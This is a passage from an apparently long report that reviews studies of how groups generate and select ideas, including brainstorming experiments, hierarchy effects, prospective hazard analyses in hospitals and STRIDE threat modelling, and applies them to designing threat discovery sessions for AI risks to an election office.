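Groups tend to discard their unusual ideas when asked for the "best" ones, because most people take "best" to mean "most practical". They seem able to recognise original ideas, and they choose more of them when asked to. Even so, a threat discovery session shouldn't let a group vote remove routes from its list.

Suppose the twelve specialists have handed in 120 entries. Before anyone can write a test, somebody has to merge the duplicates, drop what couldn't happen and decide what to study first. Any of these steps can lose ideas the session produced. For example, if an assistant files the clerk's flood of paperwork under "attempts to overload the office", next to attacks on the office's website, the busy week drops off the list and nobody will test for it. The convenor should therefore judge coverage by the list that remains after these steps.

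### More good ideas, but no better choices

People who work apart produce more ideas, and Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *Productivity is not enough*, tested whether they also choose better ones. They asked 138 students, in groups of three, for ways to improve teaching in their psychology department. The groups that talked chose their four best ideas together. The students who worked alone each chose four from their own list. A trained rater scored every idea from 1 to 5 for originality and feasibility. Rietzschel gives the results for 42 groups in his thesis. "Good" ideas scored above average on both scales, and "chosen" ideas are each group's three favourites.

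| | Worked apart | Talked |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 57.05 | 27.45 |
| Good ideas per group | 13.10 | 4.18 |
| Originality of all ideas | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Originality of chosen ideas | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Feasibility of all ideas | 3.69 | 3.94 |
| Feasibility of chosen ideas | 3.85 | 3.77 |

Students who worked apart had three times as many good ideas as those who talked in groups, but didn't choose better ones. The chosen ideas weren't significantly better than the average idea in either arrangement, so the students would have done about as well choosing at random. The number of good ideas a group had was almost uncorrelated with the originality of its choices (.02). The students were still satisfied with the chosen ideas, and those in talking groups rated their satisfaction at 7.38 out of 9.

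The students may have chosen well by a standard that the researchers didn't measure. Many of the video-recorded discussions were about particular complaints, so the groups were probably looking for solutions to problems that annoyed them. They also had few very original ideas to choose from, since the average originality score was only about 1.5.

Another limitation is that students who worked alone never saw one another's lists, so they couldn't choose from the whole pool. Two other studies let participants do so, with different results. Putman and Paulus (2003) had people work alone, then meet and choose five ideas from their combined list. These people chose more original ideas than groups that had talked throughout. Faure (2004) also found that people working apart had more original ideas, but the ideas they finally chose were no better.

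In Faure's study, everyone first picked five favourites privately, and the group then chose three ideas from those. The private step may have removed unusual ideas before anyone could argue for them. But the two studies also measured originality differently, which could explain their disagreement just as well. In Putman and Paulus's study, people who had worked apart had more original ideas to choose from, but the study didn't find that they were better at choosing. Both kinds of group fell well short of the best choice they could have made.

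### The wording of the question matters

Rietzschel first told students to look for ideas that were both original and feasible. This made no difference in two experiments, with 30 and 55 students. He suspected that people see the two qualities as opposites, so that the two parts of the request cancel each other out.

He then gave 85 students a list of 50 ideas for improving their department's teaching. He asked some to choose the four best ideas and the others to choose the four most creative. Half of the students rated every idea before choosing, while the rest chose first.

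| | Asked for the best | Asked for the most creative | Average of all 50 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality of chosen ideas | 1.96 | 2.78 | 2.18 |
| Feasibility, students who chose first | 2.87 | 2.85 | 2.94 |
| Feasibility, students who rated first | 3.13 | 2.73 | 2.94 |

Students who looked for the best ideas chose less original ones than a random draw would have. Asking students to choose creative ideas reversed this. It made the chosen ideas less feasible only among students who had rated the ideas first, perhaps because rating helped them act on their belief that an original idea must be impractical.

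The students' average originality ratings agreed closely with those of trained raters (.87). An average over 85 people can be accurate even if many of them are not, so this doesn't show that each student could spot an original idea. But it suggests that the students passed over original ideas because they didn't want them. The students who tried hardest to choose the "best" ideas also tried hardest to choose feasible and desirable ones. The later review *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* also concludes that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones.

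In a further experiment, 102 students each chose one idea from their own lists. Those told to go by originality chose ideas that scored 2.64 for originality, against 2.31 for their whole lists, and were no less feasible. Those told to go by their experience as students chose no better than chance. A convenor might well tell specialists to rely on their experience, which is good advice for judging whether a route would work but poor advice for finding routes missing from the threat model.

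The convenor could avoid the conflict between the two standards by asking about each separately. The specialists would first mark every route that the existing threat model doesn't contain, however odd it seems. They would then consider which of the marked routes are impossible.

How many ideas people keep also depends on whether they pick ideas to keep or ideas to reject. In the experiment with 55 students, those who ticked the ideas that deserved further thought kept 5.85 on average, while those who crossed out the ideas that didn't kept 10.00. Rietzschel wanted crossing out to improve the single idea that students finally chose, and it didn't. It looks more useful for coverage, because a route that stays on the list can still be tested. However, the experiment doesn't show that the additional ideas were good, and they would take up reviewers' time.

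### Choosing together after working alone

Discussion can also save original ideas from being discarded. *Enhanced Motivation and Decision Making from Going Hybrid* (2022) reports an experiment in which 150 students designed a backpack. Some worked alone for 18 minutes. Others worked alone for 6 minutes and then in groups of three, with a facilitator, for 12. Everyone was then told to be completely critical and privately chose three ideas. Finally, the groups of three met again to agree on three ideas from their members' choices. The table shows how many of the three chosen ideas coders rated as good.

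| | Alone throughout, private choice | Alone then together, private choice | Alone then together, group's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 1.74 | 2.20 | 2.42 |
| Original | 1.76 | 1.59 | 2.21 |
| Both | 1.21 | 1.29 | 1.89 |

Students who had worked together chose more useful ideas in private than students who had worked alone, but not more original ones. They could choose from three people's ideas instead of one person's, which may explain the difference. The final discussion improved the choices on all three measures, originality most of all. Students who worked alone throughout had no final discussion, so they might have improved just as much with one. Ahn and Park (2026), reviewing sessions that combine individual and group work, likewise find that working alone first may help selection, but stress that the data are limited.

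This result is encouraging for a company that needs one backpack, but when the goal is coverage, cutting ideas before the discussion is a problem, as it was in the bioengineering horizon scan. A group of three had about 51 ideas and discussed at most nine, so the clerk might never have had the chance to explain her flood of paperwork.

### What managers are good at preventing

*The Influence of Hierarchy on Idea Generation and Selection* (Keum and See, 2017) found that a hierarchy can hurt people's ability to produce ideas but help them choose among ideas. In an online experiment, 101 adults with an average of 23 years' work experience suggested ways to protect the environment. Some saw an organisation chart with a vice president who would assess their work, and the others saw a chart of equals. All of them then chose the five best ideas from among their own and 20 others, supposedly from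 colleagues.

People under the vice president had fewer ideas (6.68 versus 7.80), but the difference was significant only after Keum and See adjusted for the time people spent. The ideas they chose were more original. Both effects were small, and Keum and See used a lenient test of significance.

The clearer result was that people favoured their own ideas. Among equals, a person's own ideas made up about 28 per cent of those available but 49 per cent of those chosen. Under the vice president, their share of those chosen fell to 37 per cent. A vote at the election session might therefore partly reflect who wrote most of the list. If the two security engineers support their own and each other's entries, the clerk's entry starts at a disadvantage.

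Keum and See also studied 16 brands of a fashion retailer, using three years of sales data and 13 designers' ratings of how hierarchical each brand was. For basic clothes, which designers mostly choose from past seasons, the more hierarchical brands sold a larger share of what they produced. For trendy clothes planned months ahead, which depend on new designs, they sold a slightly smaller share. Brands can differ in other ways, so hierarchy may not have caused these differences.

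Hierarchy helped selection mainly by avoiding failures, meaning designs that sold less than half of the quantity produced. But it also made hits less likely among the new trendy designs. A retailer loses money on every unsold coat, so a cautious manager may be worth having. Keeping a bad route on a list of threats does far less harm, so the study gives no good reason to let a senior person cut the list.

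### When the choice has consequences

Students who choose ideas for an experiment have little to lose. Most of the evidence suggests that people who face real uncertainty are more cautious. Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo found in 2012 that people made to feel uncertain associated creativity with negative things more than they did practicality, although they said they valued creativity. They were also worse at recognising a creative idea. The experiments used mild uncertainty, such as a chance of extra payment, so they are only indirect evidence about professionals.

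Boudreau and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2016. They randomly assigned expert reviewers to proposals in a medical research competition with real grants, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws. Similarly, the clerk might judge a route through the post room more harshly than the disinformation researcher would.

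Criscuolo and colleagues studied how panels at a professional services firm funded research projects, and reported in 2017 that moderately novel projects did best while very novel ones lost out. Their results also suggest that panels were less receptive to novelty when they were busy and more receptive when their members had more varied expertise. A tired group at the end of a long session is therefore probably the wrong one to shorten the list.

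Creators may judge novel ideas better than managers do. In a 2016 study, Berg asked 339 circus professionals to predict how well new acts would do with audiences, then compared their predictions with the responses of more than 13,000 people. Creators predicted the success of other people's novel acts better than managers did, but had no such advantage with their own. The convenor might similarly ask specialists who have listed routes themselves to judge one another's entries, though predicting an audience's response is very different from judging whether an attack would work.

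### Who should be able to remove a route?

It makes sense for a company choosing a product to prefer feasible ideas, because it has to build whatever it chooses. A route to harm has to be feasible only for the attacker, and most of the specialists may not know enough to judge whether it is. Averaging the scores gives each of their guesses as much weight as the clerk's knowledge, and a rating round in a Delphi panel can drop her entry for the same reason.

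The alternative is to keep any route that a qualified person defends. Suppose only one of the twelve specialists knows enough to judge a particular route. That person supports it 80 per cent of the time if it would work and 10 per cent of the time if it wouldn't. The other eleven guess, each supporting any route 20 per cent of the time. In the last row of the table, two people know enough to judge the route.

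| Keep the route if | Chance of keeping a workable route | Chance of keeping an unworkable one |
|---|---|---|
| At least seven of the twelve support it | 1% | 0.3% |
| Anyone supports it | 98% | 92% |
| The one qualified person supports it | 80% | 10% |
| Either of two qualified people supports it | 96% | 19% |

If a list had 10 workable and 40 unworkable routes of this kind, the majority rule would lose almost all of the workable ones. Keeping every route that anyone supports would leave about 47 of the 50, too many to help much. If two qualified people judged each route, the reviewers would get about 17, including nearly all the workable ones. The percentages are invented, but the majority rule does badly whenever most voters are guessing and inclined to say no.

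Requiring a qualified defender has weaknesses too. The only qualified person may be the one who proposed the route, and people favour their own ideas. It would help to have a second former clerk, and to ask the defender to write down the fact that makes the route possible, such as how many letters the office can process in its busiest week. Experts can also be too strict, so a route should stay if one qualified person supports it, and a single expert's objection shouldn't be enough to remove it. Routes that nobody defends can go into a separate file for later review.

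Merging needs a similar rule. The assistant could merge two entries only if the same test or monitoring rule would catch both. A test of the office's website wouldn't detect a flood of letters, so those two entries would stay separate. When the assistant does merge entries, it should keep each version under the shared heading.

Scores are still useful for deciding which routes to study first if they cover severity as well as feasibility. Suppose one route has a 50 per cent chance of happening and would keep 100 people from voting, while another has a 2 per cent chance and would keep 10,000 from voting. Ranking by feasibility alone puts the first route far ahead, but the expected number of lost votes is 50 for the first and 200 for the second, so the team should probably study the second first.

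## Do the laboratory findings hold for expert teams doing real work?

The main laboratory findings seem to hold for professionals at work, though researchers have tested only a few of those findings there. At one national laboratory, employees who wrote down ideas alone did at least as well as colleagues who could read one another's. When teams of health professionals listed hazards, each team missed about two thirds of the hazards that a similar team found. But hardly any of these studies measured coverage, and none asked people for ideas that would be dangerous to share.

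### What a design firm gets from brainstorming

Sutton and Hargadon (1996), in *Brainstorming groups in context*, questioned whether the number of ideas is the right test at all. They studied IDEO, a product design firm that brainstorms constantly, although experiments show that people have more ideas alone. They found that the sessions had six effects that the experiments had mostly ignored. The sessions

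- helped the firm remember earlier design solutions;
- gave designers a variety of skills to use;
- encouraged designers to act on what they knew while still doubting it;
- let designers compete for status by showing technical skill;
- impressed clients;
- brought in income.

These may be good reasons for a design firm to brainstorm, but none of them shows that a group comes up with a wider range of ideas by talking together. Sutton and Hargadon observed one firm and didn't compare its sessions with designers working apart. Impressing clients won't help an election office find a threat, and competition for status could make the ballot printer more afraid of looking foolish.

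Memory is probably the most relevant benefit. A model builder who has met the former clerk might phone her six months later about a new AI system, and that call wouldn't appear in a count of the session's entries. But the two could get to know each other just as well by discussing lists they had already written.

### Four days at a national laboratory

*Improving Human Effectiveness for Extreme-Scale Problem Solving* (Dornburg, Stevens and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, an American national security research centre. Sandia's president wanted ideas on a real management problem, including how to balance managers' role with employees' sense of control and how to develop leaders.

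Of the 120 employees and contractors who enrolled, 69 contributed ideas, which they could do at any time over four days. The researchers had randomly assigned 39 of them to work alone and 30 to an online group whose members could read and build on one another's ideas. Two raters scored the ideas on seven-point scales, and the researchers used each person's highest score for each day.

| Average per contributor | Alone | Online group |
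|---|---|---|
| Ideas over four days | 25.05 | 18.63 |
| Highest originality score | 4.71 | 3.66 |
| Highest feasibility score | 3.81 | 3.29 |
| Highest effectiveness score | 4.27 | 3.59 |

The difference in the number of ideas was not statistically significant, but all three differences in quality were.

The result is weaker than it looks, because all 30 people in the online condition belonged to the same group and read the same posts, so one unproductive conversation could have lowered everyone's scores. The website was also awkward to use and didn't show which posts were new. One member complained that people were "just posting in isolation". On the other hand, the instructions mistakenly told the people working alone that they would see others' responses, which annoyed many of them and may have reduced their effort.

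The experiment also can't show which arrangement produced more distinct ideas. Dornburg and colleagues counted each person's ideas without removing duplicates between people, although they noticed that many participants had given the same ones. If 20 people working alone all asked for time to learn new skills, their answers would count as 20 ideas, rather than the one they would count as in a proper nominal group.

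In earlier experiments, online groups of about twelve did better than people working alone. Dornburg and colleagues suggest that this advantage may disappear in much larger groups, perhaps because people can't keep so many posts in mind while writing their own. That is plausible, but a single group of 30 using poor software provides little evidence about how twelve specialists with a good shared list would perform.

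People contributed more ideas on the first day than on later days, and the originality of their best ideas did not change significantly from day to day. The serial order effect may therefore apply only within a single sitting, though daily scores are a crude way to test this.

### Engineers on video calls

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, written for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrews (2022) describes a laboratory experiment by the marketing researchers Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav. Pairs suggested new uses for frisbees and bubble wrap, and those in the same room had 15 to 20 per cent more ideas than those on a video call.

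Brucks and Levav then ran a similar experiment with 1,490 engineers at a multinational company, in five countries. The engineers had a reason to try hard because the company might turn their ideas into new businesses. Pairs who met in person again had about 15 per cent more ideas. Their ideas also received higher ratings for originality and were more varied, and the variety matters more for coverage than the extra ideas do.

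Levav's explanation is that people on a video call keep their eyes on the screen to avoid seeming distracted, which narrows their thinking. In a shared room they look around, and what they see can prompt ideas. A specialist typing a list alone also uses a screen, but no partner is watching her, so she may not have this problem.

This is good evidence that a clerk and a model builder who work as a pair should talk in person. But the experiments compared two kinds of conversation and did not test people working separately. The 15 per cent gain is also small compared with that in many laboratory experiments, where nominal groups had about twice as many ideas as talking groups. Video pairs were at least as good at picking the best ideas, so the specialists could probably review their finished list online without losing much.

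### Pairs at Procter & Gamble, with and without AI

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, studied product development at Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods. The published version covers 791 professionals who attended one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. They worked on real problems from their own business units, alone or in pairs of one research specialist and one commercial specialist. Half of the groups had an AI tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

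Each person or pair wrote five ideas, chose one and developed it. Expert judges rated the result without knowing who had produced it. The table gives quality in standard deviations above the average for one person without AI.

| Who worked on the problem | Quality | Chance of a solution in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
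| Pair with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

In the last column, only the pairs with AI differed significantly from one person working without it.

The better performance of pairs than individuals in the first two rows doesn't necessarily contradict the laboratory findings, because a pair uses two people's time. The fair comparison is with two people who work separately. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two independent solutions averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, more than twice the pair's gain of 0.24. Somebody would have to choose between the two solutions, but choosing would match the pair's gain even if the judge's opinion correlated with quality at only about .43.

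The experiment can't show who would produce a wider range of ideas, because everyone had to supply exactly five. Without AI, pairs' solutions tended to be either mainly technical or mainly commercial, which suggests that one partner's view often dominated. If the clerk and a security engineer had to agree on a single list, that list might contain mostly the engineer's ideas.

AI removed much of this division. Research specialists working alone usually proposed technical ideas and commercial specialists proposed market-focused ones, but with AI the two groups' ideas were about equally technical. Dell'Acqua and colleagues see this as a benefit, because one person can then develop a balanced product. It could be a disadvantage in a threat discovery session, whose organiser invites people from different fields so that their lists will differ. Ideas can be equally technical and still differ, but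 many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's text in their final solutions.

Current models are much more capable than GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the gain in quality from AI could now be larger, but better models don't necessarily make different people's lists more varied.

### Two teams look for hazards in one clinic

Health services already run something close to a threat discovery session. In a prospective hazard analysis, a team of staff goes through a process step by step and lists what could go wrong. Researchers can give two teams the same process to analyse and see how much their lists agree.

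In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) did this at a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each of the two teams had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both had the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's work.

One team used the Structured What If Technique, in which facilitators ask what would happen if a step went wrong. The other used Healthcare Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, in which the team also scores each failure and examines the causes of the serious ones.

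| | What-if team | Failure-modes team |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other team's list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other team's list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other team's list | 33 | 42 |

The totals for shared risks differ because one broad entry sometimes matched two narrower ones. The lists also differed on serious risks. The failure-modes team gave its highest rating to 12 risks that it wanted to analyse further. None of these had a full match on the other list, and seven had no match at all.

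Potts and colleagues estimated from the overlap that about 190 risks existed. If so, each team found roughly a third of them, and the two together found 58 per cent. They counted a partial match as half a match. The estimate falls to about 150 if partial matches count in full and rises to about 258 if they don't count at all. The true number could be higher still, because the shared diagram probably led both teams to look in the same places.

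The teams also missed problems that the service already knew about. Earlier investigations had identified communication with other health services, especially family doctors, as a major problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. The choice of blood-testing machine and the safe handling of needles were largely absent too. The failure-modes team discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise.

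Potts and colleagues blame much of this on the diagram, which showed only the steps under the service's own control. The most serious risks arose when patients moved between services. The election office has similar boundaries with its ballot printer, the postal service and the courts, which a diagram of only the office's own work would leave out.

Nine of the ten participants nevertheless thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. Professionals using a structured method therefore seem to have the same problem as the students who ran out of ideas long before covering their topic.

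### Is the method to blame?

The two clinic teams differed in method, time and members, so the study can't show why their lists differed. Another study compared two multidisciplinary teams that used the same method, failure modes and effects analysis, at two hospitals in one English health trust. Both teams examined how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists.

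So each team found 34 per cent of the failures the other found, even though both used the same method on the same topic. This is close to the overlap at the London clinic. The similarity suggests that the disagreement comes less from the method than from who is on the team, or from which ideas happen to occur to them that day.

If each team independently finds a third of the hazards, two teams would together find 56 per cent, three would find 70 per cent and five would find 87 per cent. Real gains would probably be smaller, because some hazards are hard for every team to see. But the second team in this calculation still adds far more than most organisations seem to expect. Of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used only one method.

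The same calculation doesn't apply directly to the twelve specialists. Splitting them into two teams would leave one team without the only former clerk, and that team would have almost no chance of finding the paperwork flood. A convenor who wants two independent teams needs two people from each important background.

### Checking a list against what went wrong

Overlap between lists shows that teams miss things, but not whether those things matter. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the two hospital teams' lists with incidents staff had reported over three years. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind the teams had listed and nine were not.

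Seven of those nine were missed doses, and the other two were drugs prescribed by the wrong route. The teams had therefore overlooked only two kinds of failure, but missed doses were the most commonly reported kind of all. Hospital staff presumably knew that patients sometimes miss a dose. It was probably too ordinary to come to mind, or they thought it too obvious to write down.

Reported incidents are an incomplete set of answers because staff don't report everything. They would be even less complete for a session about AI, since the most serious harm may never have happened before. But checking a new list against past incidents takes little time, and it would have caught the omission of missed doses.

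The scores were no more reliable than the lists. The teams' estimates of how often a failure occurred bore little relation to how often staff reported it. Shebl and colleagues also criticise the usual way of ranking failures, in which a team rates severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three ratings. Failures rated 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both score 192. Raising severity by one point moves the first to 256 but the second only to 216, although the scale provides no basis for giving one step more weight than the other. Multiplying an estimated chance by an estimated number of affected voters avoids this problem, because both are real quantities.

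Chemical plants have had longer to improve their reviews. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses (2009)* notes that US regulators have required these reviews for some dangerous processes since the early 1990s, yet accident investigations still find hazards that reviewers failed to notice or take seriously. These investigations can't show how often reviews fail, because they exclude plants where a review prevented an accident.

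Tew and Bridges (2017), in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis*, estimate that most reviews cover less than 10 per cent of the hazards that arise while a plant is starting up, shutting down or undergoing maintenance while still running. They work for a consulting company, so they have some interest in finding other people's reviews inadequate. But the pattern is plausible, since a team will usually imagine a plant running normally. The clerk's busy week is a similar departure from normal work, and specialists who picture an ordinary day at the election office could easily miss it.

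A 2025 article from AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists ten common failings of these reviews. Two of them, too little team involvement and too little documentation of past incidents, are easier to fix than a lack of imagination.

### Finding threats to software

Microsoft's STRIDE is a standard method software engineers use to list threats. Its name comes from six categories of threat, including pretending to be somebody else, tampering with data and making a service unavailable. Engineers draw a diagram of the system and consider which categories apply to each part.

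*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) tested the technique with 57 final-year master's students in computer science. It measured how many valid threats the students found per hour and how accurate their results were. According to *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), it also measured recall, the share of known threats that people find. Recall equals coverage if the researchers' list of threats is complete.

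This design comes closer to what a convenor needs than a comparison of two teams' lists, because it has a set of answers to check against. But the students weren't working security engineers, and software is easier to diagram than an election office, where a diagram of the computers would leave out the pile of unopened post.

In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study, one in which people considered risk early and one in which they left it until last. Those who considered risk early found twice as many high-priority threats and worked out more detailed attack scenarios. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early.

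Choosing between them is like choosing between finding the best idea and covering the whole list. A team that considers risk early focuses on what already looks serious, which helps when time is short. But if it starts with the highest risks, it might never reach the paperwork flood, which most of the specialists would rate low. A case study like this can't show how large these differences would be elsewhere.

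### What nobody in these studies tested

Each of these studies lacks at least one feature that a direct test of a threat discovery session would need.

| Study | Who took part | Was it risky to speak? | Known answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dornburg and colleagues | Laboratory staff | Slightly, as some criticised management | No |
| Brucks and Levav | Engineers | Little apparent risk | No |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Product professionals | Little apparent risk | No |
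| Potts and colleagues | Clinic staff | Slightly, as they discussed their own service's faults | Partly, from earlier safety work |
| Shebl and colleagues | Hospital staff | Slightly, for the same reason | Partly, from reported incidents |
| Scandariato and colleagues | Students | Little apparent risk | Yes |

None of these studies combines working specialists, dangerous ideas and a known set of answers. The hazard studies found that teams miss a lot, but they also didn't compare teams whose members talked to each other against the same number of people working separately, so they don't show which format would miss less.

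Researchers could run a better test using a fictional election office with perhaps 40 planted weaknesses, including some that only a clerk or a printer would be likely to recognise. They would randomly assign real specialists to list weaknesses either through group discussion or separately. The share of planted weaknesses on each list would measure coverage directly.

Such a test would require many specialists. Suppose one format finds 60 per cent of the weaknesses and the other finds 40 per cent, and that results typically vary by 15 percentage points between sessions of the same format. Researchers would need about ten sessions of each format to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With twelve specialists per session, that is 240 people, many of them in rare occupations. Teams of four would reduce the number to 80.

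A fictional office would also remove much of the danger that makes specialists hold back. To measure what they leave unsaid, the researchers could have a trusted person interview each specialist privately afterwards and record which planted weaknesses the specialist had noticed but not mentioned. The test would still cover only weaknesses that its designers had thought of. Comparing real lists with later incidents would avoid this limit, but it could take years, and a threat that the office prevented might never appear in the records.
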